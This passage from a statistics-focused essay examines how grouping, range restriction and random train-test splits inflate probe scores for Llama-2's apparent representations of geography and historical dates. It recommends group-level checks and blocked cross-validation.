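This is a weighted average of R_B and r_W. As *n* grows, the weight on R_B grows and the result moves away from the entity-level correlation towards R_B. For positive correlations, it follows that:

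- Averaging inflates the correlation if R_B is larger than r_W. In the 0.93 example, R_B is 1 and r_W is 0.
- Averaging preserves the correlation if R_B equals r_W, or if the groups are random and so have no shared component.
- Averaging weakens the correlation if R_B is smaller than r_W, and can reverse it if R_B is negative.

If the shares differ between the two variables, averaging can raise the correlation even when R_B and r_W are equal. Robinson gave a condition that also covers unequal shares. A positive correlation is larger between groups than between individuals whenever r_W is no larger than r. He thought this condition usually held in census data, because people in the same area tend to be alike, but there is no reason to assume that it holds for probes. It fails in the example with independent country components, where r_W is 0.5 and r is 0.40.

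The within-group and between-group parts of a correlation can also cancel. Snijders describes a study of 260 bank employees in 31 work groups that measured how much control they had over their jobs and how many symptoms of poor psychological health they reported. The overall correlation was close to zero, at −0.05. Within groups it was −0.19, so employees with more control than their colleagues tended to report fewer symptoms. Across group averages it was +0.31. After allowing for chance differences between the averages, Snijders estimated the correlation between the underlying group components at 0.67.

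The total correlation is near zero because the between-group and within-group parts largely cancel. Differences between groups accounted for 37% of the variance in job control and 7% of the variance in symptoms. The between-group part is therefore √(0.37 × 0.07) × 0.67 = 0.11, and the within-group part is √(0.63 × 0.93) × (−0.19) = −0.15. They add up to −0.04, close to the observed −0.05. A probe's weak entity-level score could also hide correlations of opposite sign between and within groups.

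### Sorting entities by the value to be predicted

Researchers also average over groups other than places. They often sort entities by their true value, divide them into bins and plot the average prediction in each bin. This almost guarantees a higher correlation than the individual predictions would give.

Abel and Waugh demonstrated the effect with 80 low-income families in an American city. Across individual families, the squared correlation between monthly income and weekly food consumption was 0.24. It rose to 0.75 when they averaged the families within seven income bands, and to 0.78 when they used bands of food consumption instead. When they grouped the families into 16 cells by both variables, it rose only to 0.30.

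Grouping families into income bands preserves almost all the differences in income but averages away most of the differences in food consumption among families with similar incomes. In the decomposition, η_x is close to 1, so the within-group term is close to 0 and r_B is approximately r/η_y. Since η_y cannot exceed 1, averaging can hardly weaken the correlation.

Unlike the correlation, the slope barely changed with averaging. An extra dollar of monthly income was associated with about 10.5 cents more spending on food per week, whether Abel and Waugh used individual families or weighted averages of income bands. A binned plot can therefore show how a probe's average prediction changes with the true value, but the tightness of its points is weak evidence of how accurately the probe predicts a single entity.

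### Removing noise or removing real variation

A higher correlation after averaging is sometimes closer to the truth. Bliese and colleagues illustrate this with 100 rooms at different temperatures. Ten people estimate the temperature of each room, and ten others do the same the next day. Individual estimates are inaccurate, so single estimates from the two days correlate only weakly. But everyone in a room is estimating the same temperature, and an average of ten estimates is more accurate than one. In the simulation behind this example, averages of ten correlate at 0.61, which is much closer to the true value of 1 than the entity-level correlation of 0.147.

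Averaging a probe's predictions for one town over several prompts can remove noise in the same way. Averaging over the towns in a country is different, because it removes real differences in income, not just noise. The 0.93 is a fair estimate of how well the probe's country averages match the true ones, but averaging has removed the evidence that the probe cannot tell a country's towns apart.

The formulas give the same result whether the 0.8 of individual variation consists of errors or of real differences. Bliese and colleagues stress that statistical tools cannot show whether a correlation rose because the averages are more reliable or because they measure something else. Among 7,382 American soldiers in 99 companies, the correlation between working hours and well-being was −0.16 across individuals, −0.11 within companies and −0.71 across company averages. Averaging made both measures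 more reliable, but it may also have changed what the hours measured. A soldier may work long hours for many reasons, but an entire company rarely works 14 hours a day unless someone orders it to.

Repeated measurements can partly show whether averaging removes noise or real differences. In the bank study, 63% of the variance in job control was between employees in the same group, but measurement error accounted for only 6% of the total variance. Averaging within groups would therefore have removed mostly real differences between people. For a probe, a researcher could compare the income labels with a second source and repeat the predictions with reworded prompts. If a town's deviation from its country's average appears in both income sources, it is probably not noise in the labels. Stable predictions are weaker evidence, because a probe can make the same mistake about a town under every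 prompt.

Some researchers also correct the correlation of averages for the noise that remains. They usually divide it by the reliability of the averages, but the result can be badly wrong when entities are correlated within groups. In the example with independent country components, averages of five towns have a correlation of 0.22 and a reliability of 0.2/0.36 = 0.56. Dividing the correlation by the reliability gives 0.40, although the true correlation between the country components is 0. The entire 0.22 comes from the relationship among towns, which averaging only five towns does not remove.

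*Relationships Between Shared Group Properties* (Maltarich, Bliese and Carpenter, 2026) reports similar errors in simulations of the two adjustments that meta-analyses of work teams use most. Both often overestimated the true relationship, sometimes severely. To avoid the error in the town example, a researcher would first divide the within-country covariance by the number of towns, 0.4/5 = 0.08, and subtract the result from the covariance between the country averages. That leaves a covariance of 0 between the country components, the correct value.

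## Separating differences between groups from differences within groups

Published probe scores rarely show how much of a pooled correlation comes from differences between groups rather than within them. A researcher who has the true values, the probe's predictions and a group label for each entity can calculate this in minutes. If the activations are also available, the researcher can test whether they contain information the original probe missed about differences within groups.

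### The procedure

1. Compute the between-group share of the true values. If group *g* has n_g entities and an average of ȳ_g,

   η² = Σ n_g(ȳ_g − ȳ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

An η² of 0.96 leaves only 4% of the variance within groups. The probe can be compared with a group-mean oracle, which predicts the average of the training entities in each test entity's true group. The oracle's R² on the test entities is usually close to η². A second check subtracts each group's mean from the true values and from the predictions, then correlates what remains. The oracle scores 0 here because it makes the same prediction for every member of a group. A third check subtracts each group's average activation from the activations of its members, trains a new probe on the result and computes its within-group correlation.

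If the four western towns in the earlier example are one country and the four eastern towns another, the countries' average incomes are 3 and 5. The squared deviations from the overall average add up to 24, and differences between the countries account for 8 of that, so η² is 0.33. An oracle that predicts 3 for every western town and 5 for every eastern one also has an R² of 0.33. The probe's within-country correlation was 0 and its R² was −0.33, so it did worse than the oracle, which uses only the country.

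A probe that scores higher than the oracle must have captured some differences within groups. A probe that scores lower may also have captured some, but we can only determine this from the within-group correlations.

### What the Llama-2 scores consist of

Barenholtz ran these checks on two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, the world places and the historical figures, and kept their split into training and test names. Barenholtz grouped the places by country and the figures by century of death, and tested Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

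Barenholtz also trained the same kind of probe on static word vectors from two older systems, GloVe and Word2Vec, representing each name by the average of its words' vectors. This probe uses no processing of the name in context. The scores below cover 6,690 test places and 7,316 test figures. Paired scores are for latitude and longitude.

| Representation | R², places | r within continents | r within countries | R², year of death | r within centuries |
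|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.39 / 0.18 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Country or century oracle | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

For places, η² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The country oracle scores higher than Llama-2-7B on both coordinates, so the pooled score of 0.88 is not evidence that the activations encode where a place is within its country.

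In a further test, Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country. This removed all predicted differences within countries, yet it raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. For the score to rise that much, the original predictions must have varied within countries roughly one and a half times as widely as the true coordinates, and that variation must have been mostly unrelated to the true variation.

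The size of the groups also matters, because a within-group correlation can come from differences between smaller groups inside them. Llama-2's latitude correlation within continents is 0.80, but the country oracle scores 0.92 on the same measure, so the 0.80 isn't necessarily evidence of ordering within countries. It therefore makes sense to repeat the calculation for the smallest groups that contain enough entities.

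The century oracle's perfect score is less informative than the country oracle's because centuries are intervals of the death year itself, whereas countries are not defined by latitude. The country η² of 0.96 is therefore a finding about where the world's places lie. The century η² of 0.996 follows almost automatically from the choice of groups, since people who died in the same century died less than a hundred years apart, in a dataset spanning nearly 2,800 years. A more useful comparison is an oracle given only a figure's era (before 500, 500 to 1400, or later), which reaches an R² of 0.80, slightly above Llama-2-7B's 0.78.

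Barenholtz concludes that Llama-2's advantage over the word vectors lies mostly in assigning figures to the right century and places to the right country. "Right century" overstates Llama-2's accuracy. The median error for figures was 95 years for Llama-2, 133 for Pythia and 175 for GloVe, so well over half of Llama-2's predictions probably fall in the wrong century, though many will be in a neighbouring one.

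Most of Llama-2-7B's advantage over GloVe arises as its layers process the name. Vector size explains little of the advantage. Llama-2 represents each name with 4,096 numbers and GloVe with only 300, but compressing Llama-2's activations to 300 numbers barely lowered its scores, to 0.86 and 0.87 for places and 0.76 for year of death. Combining the pieces of a name doesn't explain the advantage either. When Barenholtz averaged the vectors that enter Llama-2's first layer over all of a name's tokens, the scores were only 0.53 and 0.60 for places and 0.52 for year of death.

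### How word associations carry coarse location

To see what a probe on GloVe could be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of eastern or western place names. Eastern names were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western names were closer to words tied to American universities, such as "purdue" and "baylor". Although these words don't contain coordinates, a single word's similarity to the place names correlated with the places' latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

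Country names mattered more than most other words for predicting latitude. Barenholtz removed the 20 directions in GloVe's vectors that best captured country names and trained a new probe. The R² for latitude fell by 0.095, compared with an average of 0.032 when the directions came from matched sets of random words. Most of the geographic signal remained, so it does not depend on country names alone.

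Averaged word vectors cannot tell apart two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector. That vector is based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it shares links with. The scores below cover only the 89% of places and 63% of figures that have these entity vectors.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
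|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² for places, and their R² for year of death is within chance variation of Llama-2's. Fixed associations are enough to produce most of the probe's performance once a name has been linked to the right article.

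But two representations can have a similar R² without containing the same information. Pythia's median error for places is less than half that of the entity vectors. R² squares the errors, so a minority of very large errors probably lowers Pythia's R² about as much as moderate errors on most places lower that of the entity vectors.

The comparison also favours the entity vectors in two ways that Barenholtz acknowledges. Each vector is already matched to an entity, whereas a language model has to infer the entity from its name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. The comparison shows that word associations could explain most of the score, but not that Llama-2 contains nothing beyond them.

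### Removing country identity and training a new probe

The results so far suggest that the models encode little about where places lie within their countries, but the last step of the procedure suggests that they encode more.

Barenholtz took the activations of Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B and subtracted everything that a linear model could predict from each item's country or century. This is nearly the same as subtracting each group's average activation. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from model representations, proves that this kind of subtraction is the smallest change that leaves the activations uncorrelated with the group labels.

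For places, the subtraction removed only a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations, but R² fell to 0.01 or less. A new probe trained on what remained nevertheless ordered places within countries much better than the original probe did.

| | Original probe, r within groups | New probe after removal, r within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, latitude | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Llama-2-7B, longitude | 0.23 | 0.53 |
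| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Pythia-2.8B, latitude | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-2.8B, longitude | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.10 | 0.09 |

An R² of 0.01 is compatible with a within-country correlation of 0.55 because only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries. A correlation of 0.55 there can add at most 0.04 × 0.55², or about 0.01, to the pooled R².

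An invented example shows why the original probe made so little use of it. Suppose a coordinate has a variance of 1, with 0.96 between countries and 0.04 within them. The activations contain two signals:

- The country signal is the country's average coordinate plus irrelevant variation among places in the same country, with a variance of 0.10.
- The local signal is the place's position relative to its country's average, plus noise with a variance of 0.08.

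The best linear probe gives the country signal a weight of 0.96/1.06 = 0.91 and the local signal a weight of 0.04/0.12 = 0.33. The large weight on the country signal lets the probe distinguish countries, but it also adds irrelevant variation that swamps the local signal. Subtracting each country's average activation leaves only irrelevant variation in the country signal, so a new probe gives it zero weight and uses the local signal alone. With these variances, the results closely resemble those for Llama-2's longitude.

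| | Invented example | Llama-2-7B, longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled R² | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| r within countries, original probe | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| R² after averaging predictions by country | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| r within countries, new probe after removal | 0.58 | 0.53 |

This shows that a low within-country correlation from a pooled probe is weak evidence that the activations lack local information, because the probe's weights minimise total error and nearly all of the variance is between countries. It doesn't show that Llama-2 stores locations in two such signals.

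Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Adversarial Concept Search*, where they used the angles between concepts' activations to predict which combinations of concepts a model would get wrong. Differences between broad clusters, such as types of prompt, dominated the angles. Subtracting each cluster's average activation improved the predictions.

The correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 measure how much the activations reveal about a place's position once its country is known, because the removal step uses the true country of every test place. They also pool deviations from all countries. Large countries dominate the result because places in Russia or Brazil can lie much further from their country's average than places in Belgium can, so a researcher should also report correlations for individual countries.

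The result also doesn't show where the local information comes from. Barenholtz found that some of it is also present in static word vectors (GloVe). Removing the part of Llama-2's activations that GloVe could predict beyond what country alone predicts lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing an equal amount of variance along random directions left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Some of the local information may also come from clues in the names.

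The new probe should be linear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that activations can still depend on the group after the group averages are made equal. Two countries can have the same average activation but different patterns of variation around it, and a nonlinear probe might use those patterns to recover the country.

### Range restriction

Within-group correlations are also low because each group covers a narrower range of values. Like R², a correlation usually falls when the range shrinks, even if the predictions are as accurate as before. An error of 95 years hardly matters when comparing Julius Caesar with Napoleon, but it makes ordering two people who died in the same century almost impossible.

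Psychologists call this range restriction. It arises, for example, when a university wants to know how well its entrance exam predicts success but has results only for the applicants it admitted. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard correction, often called Thorndike's correction, which estimates the correlation in the full group from the correlation in the selected one. The correction assumes that the relationship is linear and that the errors have the same spread across the range.

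Run in reverse, the same formula predicts how low the within-group correlation should be if the probe is equally accurate everywhere. Treating R² as the squared correlation and 1 − η² as the share of variance that remains within groups gives

expected within-group r = √[R²(1 − η²) / (1 − R²η²)]

For Llama-2's latitude probe, the formula gives √[0.88 × 0.04 / (1 − 0.88 × 0.96)] = 0.48. The table compares the formula's values with the correlations Barenholtz observed.

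| | Latitude: expected / observed | Longitude: expected / observed | Year of death: expected / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

For year of death, range restriction accounts for almost the entire drop. A continuous but imprecise timeline, with errors of the same size in every period, would produce a within-century correlation of about 0.12. The low correlation therefore does not show that Llama-2 merely sorts people into centuries, although it does mean that the probe provides almost no evidence about the order of deaths within a century.

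For places, the observed correlations are clearly lower than range restriction predicts, so the original probes order places within countries less well than an equally imprecise map would. This supports Barenholtz's conclusion that the probes mostly sort places by country. But the new probe's correlations for Llama-2, 0.55 and 0.53, are above the expected 0.48 and 0.42, so the limitation comes at least partly from the pooled probe rather than from the activations.

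The formula fits centuries better than countries because a century restricts the death year directly, while a country restricts latitude only indirectly, so the expected values for places are rough. Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty by also reporting errors in kilometres or years, which do not depend on the spread of the sample.

### When the groups are languages or models

Countries and centuries are natural groups for places and dates, but any label that divides a dataset can create the same problem. Two studies of African languages show how pooling can exaggerate, hide or reverse a relationship. Both studies predict a model's performance, so they are evidence about the effects of pooling but not about whether models represent facts about the world.

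In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, Ogunade (2026) looked for a way to identify questions worth passing from a small language model to a larger one. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 600 test examples in each of 15 languages. Ogunade computed statistics from a model's activations on each example and correlated them with the gain from using the larger model, measured as the change in the probability assigned to the right answer.

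Angular dispersion measures how widely the vectors for a text's tokens differ in direction. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions those vectors occupy. The correlations below are rank correlations adjusted for the small model's confidence and for the text's length and tokenisation.

| Statistic | η² across languages | Pooled correlation | Correlation within languages |
|---|---|---|---|
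| Angular dispersion, layer 8 | 0.757 | +0.296 | +0.061 |
| Effective rank, layer 12 | 0.040 | −0.009 | −0.127 |

Effective rank has the stronger relationship within languages, although −0.127 is still weak. Someone choosing between these statistics by their pooled correlations would discard effective rank and keep angular dispersion. With every signal Ogunade tested, using the larger model selectively was no more accurate than using it for every question.

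The η² in this table is calculated for the statistic computed from the activations, while Barenholtz's η² is calculated for the true coordinates and dates. Reporting both is useful. In all three models whose activations Ogunade examined, angular dispersion was the statistic that depended most on the language, and effective rank was the one that depended on it least.

Ogunade also tested whether a statistic's η² predicts how much pooling inflates its correlation. Across 27 combinations of model, layer and statistic, the relationship was +0.415, but its 95% interval ran from −0.031 to +0.737 and one model accounted for most of it. η² alone is a poor guide, probably because the between-group part of a correlation in the decomposition formula also depends on the other variable's η² and on how closely the group averages agree. Ogunade therefore recommends reporting η² beside any pooled correlation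 to warn readers of possible inflation, but not to correct for it.

Pooling reversed the relationship in a study of cross-lingual transfer, in which a model learns a task in one language and then performs it in another. In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) wanted to predict which language would be best to train on. Their main measure, the cosine gap, is the average similarity between a model's embeddings of a sentence and its translation, minus the average similarity between its embeddings of arbitrary pairs of sentences. They compared the cosine gap with accuracy at finding names and dates in text, measured by F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, for 132 ordered pairs of languages in each of three models.

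| | Language pairs | Correlation of cosine gap with F1 | Average cosine gap | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | 132 | +0.60 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| AfroXLM-R | 132 | +0.37 | 0.010 | 0.55 |
| Serengeti | 132 | +0.51 | 0.004 | 0.52 |
| All three pooled | 396 | −0.18 | | |

In every model, pairs of languages with a larger gap tended to transfer better. But AfriBERTa had by far the largest average gap and the lowest average accuracy, and this difference between models outweighed the pattern within them.

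This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in a whole population reverses in each of its subgroups. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with simplified figures for admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Overall, 84% of male applicants and 78% of female applicants were admitted. Yet women had higher admission rates in both faculties, at 97% to 91% in one and 33% to 20% in the other. Their overall rate was lower because a larger share of them applied to the faculty that rejected most of its applicants.

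Kievit and colleagues caution that splitting the data does not show what caused the pattern. Which correlation to use depends on the decision. For someone who has already chosen a model and needs a training language, the relevant correlation is the one within that model. The pooled figure of −0.18 does not help in choosing between models either, because it mixes comparisons of languages with comparisons of models, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

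### Does knowing the country count?

A defender of the claim that Llama-2 represents space could reply that a place's country and the century of a person's death are themselves facts about the world. A model that places Lyon in France has learned some geography, even if it cannot determine whether Lyon is north or south of Bordeaux.

People also rely on this kind of knowledge. In *Reasoning About Geography*, Friedman and Brown (2000) asked people to estimate the latitudes and longitudes of cities. They argue that most of the biases in these estimates come from reasoning about countries and regions, not from distorted mental images. Someone who doesn't know the latitude of Athens might reason that Greece is in Europe but has a warm climate, and guess 15° north, when the true figure is 38°. Friedman and Brown consider the "mental map" a misleading analogy even for human knowledge of geography.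 If people can know geography without an accurate internal map, a model that lacks one may also know some geography.

The reply supports the claim that Llama-2's activations contain real information about where named places are, usually enough to identify the right part of the world, and the corresponding claim about historical periods. It does not show that the pooled score demonstrates detailed knowledge within countries. The evidence for such knowledge comes from the probe trained after removing country identity, and it is much weaker than an R² of 0.88 suggests.

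It also leaves open whether the model represents how countries are arranged. Suppose a model's activations contained only a separate label for each country, with every label equally different from every other. France's label would be no closer to Spain's than to Fiji's. A linear probe could still learn each label's average coordinates and would score about 0.96, like the oracle. The geography would come from the coordinates in the probe's training data. Llama-2-7B's 4,096 activations are more than enough for these labels, since the test places come from 273 countries and territories.

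If the activations reflect the arrangement of countries, a probe should be able to place some countries it wasn't trained on. Barenholtz tested this by withholding each of five continents in turn. Llama-2-7B's R² fell from 0.89 with random splits to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average for every place. The other representations also scored below zero, including the Wikipedia entity vectors, which scored −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude.

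Some of these failures are due more to the difficulty of the test than to the model. When the Americas were left out of the training data, hardly any of the remaining places lay at American longitudes, and Llama-2's median error for those longitudes was 152 degrees. Asia's latitudes overlap much more with those of other continents, and the median error for them was only 6.5 degrees, compared with about 3 for random splits.

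With dates, the language models did better than the static vectors. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods of equal size and withheld each in turn. Llama-2-7B scored an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while GloVe scored −0.11, Word2Vec −0.16 and the entity vectors −0.27. Llama-2's 0.19 is poor compared with the 0.78 from random splits. But the random splits, which put every period in the training data, had hidden a difference between the models, because the entity vectors almost matched Llama-2 on year of death.

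## Testing the probe on whole regions or periods it has not seen

Most probe scores come from a random split, in which the researcher shuffles the entities, trains the probe on perhaps 80% of them and scores it on the rest. Nearly every test entity then has close neighbours in the training set. With an 80:20 split, the chance that none of a town's five nearest neighbours is in the training set is about 1 in 3,000. A probe can therefore score well by giving each town roughly the same answer as the towns around it. To find out whether it can do more, a researcher has to run a held-out-group test, which withholds whole countries, centuries or other groups from training.

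### Spatial autocorrelation

Relying on neighbours works because nearby places tend to be alike, a tendency that statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. The usual measure is Moran's I:

I = (n / Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ) × Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) / Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here *n* is the number of places, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if places *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The formula multiplies together the two deviations from the overall average for each pair of neighbours. It then takes the mean of these products and divides it by the variance. A positive value means that neighbours tend to fall on the same side of the average. If location made no difference, the expected value would be −1/(n − 1), which is close to 0 when *n* is large.

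The eight towns in the earlier example form ten pairs of neighbours. The product of the two towns' income deviations averages 1 across these pairs, and the variance of income is 3, so Moran's I is 0.33. Its expected value would be −0.14 if the same incomes were placed at random. The statistic is better for detecting autocorrelation than for ranking datasets. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out that its values are not comparable across different spatial patterns in *TorchSpatial*, a benchmark for models that take location as an input.

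Coordinates are an extreme case, since neighbouring places have similar latitudes by definition. A probe can predict latitude if neighbouring places merely have similar activations, which could result from shared vocabulary. Likewise, a probe can predict dates if activations are similar for people who lived at about the same time.

### The country-membership objection

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the previous section's objection that a probe could produce a good world map from country labels alone. They expected Llama-2 to have a nearly independent feature for each country, active for places in that country. A probe could then estimate a place's latitude by multiplying each feature by its country's latitude and adding up the results.

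Suppose there are only three countries, with average latitudes of 62° for Norway, 43° for Italy and 0° for Kenya. The activations contain three features, one per country. A probe trained on all three learns

latitude = 62 × Norway + 43 × Italy + 0 × Kenya

and puts both Oslo (60°) and Tromsø (70°) at 62°. Now we withhold Norway. Its feature is 0 for every training place, so the ridge penalty keeps its weight at 0. What the probe predicts for Norway then depends on what else the activations contain.

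| Contents of the activations | Prediction for Norway when withheld |
|---|---|
| Country labels | 21.5° |
| Country and continent labels | about 32° |
| A feature proportional to latitude | 62° |

These figures are for a probe with a constant term and a very small penalty. With country labels alone, the probe predicts a latitude for Norway halfway between Italy's and Kenya's, because the labels don't show how Norway differs from either. With a latitude feature, it predicts Norway's latitude correctly, because it can learn the conversion to degrees from the other two countries.

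The middle row is harder to interpret. The activations still contain only labels, but because Norway shares the "Europe" label with Italy, the probe moves it north, though not far enough.

### Gurnee and Tegmark's held-out blocks

Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one block at a time and measured the proximity error for its entities. A place's proximity error is the share of entities whose predicted positions are closer to the place's true position than its own predicted position is. The error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.5 by chance. They preferred this measure to kilometres because a 500 km error matters more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. The figures below are averages over blocks for the 70-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the increase in error as a share of the gap between the ordinary error and chance.

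| Withheld block | Error, ordinary split | Error, block withheld | Advantage over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 0.071 | 0.164 | 22% |
| US states | 0.121 | 0.188 | 18% |
| New York boroughs | 0.262 | 0.433 | 72% |
| Centuries (historical figures) | 0.115 | 0.119 | 1% |
| Decades (songs, films and books) | 0.105 | 0.122 | 4% |
| Years (headlines) | 0.182 | 0.200 | 6% |

The probes did better than chance on every kind of block, so the activations contain more than a set of unrelated country labels. The New York probe was already weak, and it lost most of its performance in this test. Part of that drop may be due to the size of the blocks, since the city has only five boroughs and withholding one removes a large part of the map.

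The good results for dates came from an easier test, because a withheld century usually has a century of training data on either side and the probe only has to interpolate. Withholding larger blocks can give much worse results. When Barenholtz withheld whole continents, Llama-2-7B's R² fell below zero.

Plots of the withheld countries and states showed that the probes generally placed them in the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinate system and that the probe memorises the conversion to latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that a hierarchy of labels could also explain the results. Norway's move from 21.5° to 32° shows that continent labels alone can produce the right direction but the wrong position.

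The size of the error does not rule this out either. If a probe placed each withheld country at random within the right continent, and that continent contained a third of the dataset's places, the expected proximity error would be about 0.17, close to the observed 0.164.

Gurnee and Tegmark also withheld whole types of entity from training, because a probe might learn one latitude direction for cities and another for natural landmarks. The error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. The error for songs, films and books rose from 0.159 to 0.271, although the probe still ordered the withheld works well by date. They suggest that its predicted dates were too early or too late overall because the types have different typical dates.

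### Choosing the blocks

The main guide to designing such tests comes from ecology. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, advise researchers to examine how the data depend on one another, decide what the model has to predict, and choose blocks to match. For a probe, the procedure could run as follows:

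1. Choose the kind of block from the claim. A claim about how countries are arranged calls for withholding countries, and a claim about the order of events within a century calls for withholding decades or years.
2. Measure how far similarity extends in the true values. A variogram plots how much pairs of places differ against the distance between them, and the distance at which the curve levels off is the range of autocorrelation. Blocks should be at least that wide.
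3. Leave a gap around each block. As *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches for models of spatially structured data* (2023) points out, places at the edge of a block remain much closer to the training data than places at its centre.
4. Check that the remaining training data still cover the range of values in the block. If they do not, the test also requires the probe to extrapolate.
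5. Choose the ridge penalty by withholding blocks within the training set. Gurnee and Tegmark chose it by leaving out single entities, which favours weights that work well when close neighbours are available.
6. Report the score for every block, and repeat the test with larger blocks.

Two recent studies set the size of their blocks by the measured range. *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026) divided 152 sewage treatment works into ten blocks, with a grid size roughly matching the measured range for norovirus concentrations. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) tested models on a plant and a fish species. Random splits overstated the models' AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect model) by up to 0.16, and using blocks as wide as the range largely removed this bias.

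The autocorrelation range is a minimum for the width of a block. In simulations by Roberts and colleagues on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, autocorrelation in the model's errors extended about 10 cells. Blocks had to be substantially wider than that to give a good estimate of the error on new data, although a buffer of about 10 cells around a single test cell was enough. They recommend measuring the range in the raw data as well as in the errors, because a model that has overfitted the spatial pattern can leave errors that look random.

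When the groups are nested, a researcher can hold out larger and larger ones until the score stops falling. Roberts and colleagues did this with satellite tracks of 43 elk in Canada. A model of the animals' habitat choices seemed outstanding when each elk contributed to both training and test data, but did notably worse on elk it had not seen. Separating elk with overlapping ranges did not lower the score further, so the individual animal was a large enough block. For a probe, the groups might be towns, then provinces, countries and continents. Buckmann and colleagues used an intermediate level, grouping counties by state in their validation.

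### Resampling whole groups

Neighbouring locations also make a score look more precise than it is. If a probe places one Norwegian town too far south, it will probably do the same to nearby towns, so a thousand Norwegian towns provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests would.

The design effect, a quantity from survey sampling, gives a rough idea of the loss. If *n* entities fall into groups of *m*, and the correlation between members of the same group (the intraclass correlation) is ρ, the sample carries about as much information as

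n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent entities. For 5,000 entities in groups of 100 with an intraclass correlation of 0.9, the denominator is 90.1 and the result is about 55, barely more than the number of groups. This changes what a score can support. With 5,000 independent entities, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.52. With 55, the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.68.

The formula is exact only for averages over groups of equal size. For a probe, the similarity of the errors matters as well as the similarity of the true values. If the errors are less alike within countries than the coordinates are, the effective sample is larger. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the same 5,000 entities would count as about 460 independent ones.

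Resampling whole groups avoids estimating ρ. A researcher with data from 50 countries draws 50 of them with replacement, so some can appear more than once, then keeps every place in each country drawn and recomputes the score. After at least a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores give an approximate 95% confidence interval. If the researcher also retrains the probe each time, all copies of a country must stay on the same side of the split, or the probe will be tested on places it was trained on.

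The method requires enough groups to give a trustworthy interval. Five boroughs are too few, so it is better to report each borough's score.

### The dispute over blocked cross-validation

Cross-validation repeats the split so that each part of the data, or fold, serves once as the test set. Researchers who map forests, soils and species disagree about whether those folds should be random or spatial.

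Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) made a well-known case for spatial folds in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They used an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to train a model that predicts forest biomass from satellite and environmental data. The model's R² was 0.53 with random folds, but 0.14 when they grouped the data into 44 spatial clusters and withheld each in turn. They also tested the model on single locations after removing all training data within a given radius. When that radius exceeded about 100 km, the model did no better than predicting the average biomass.

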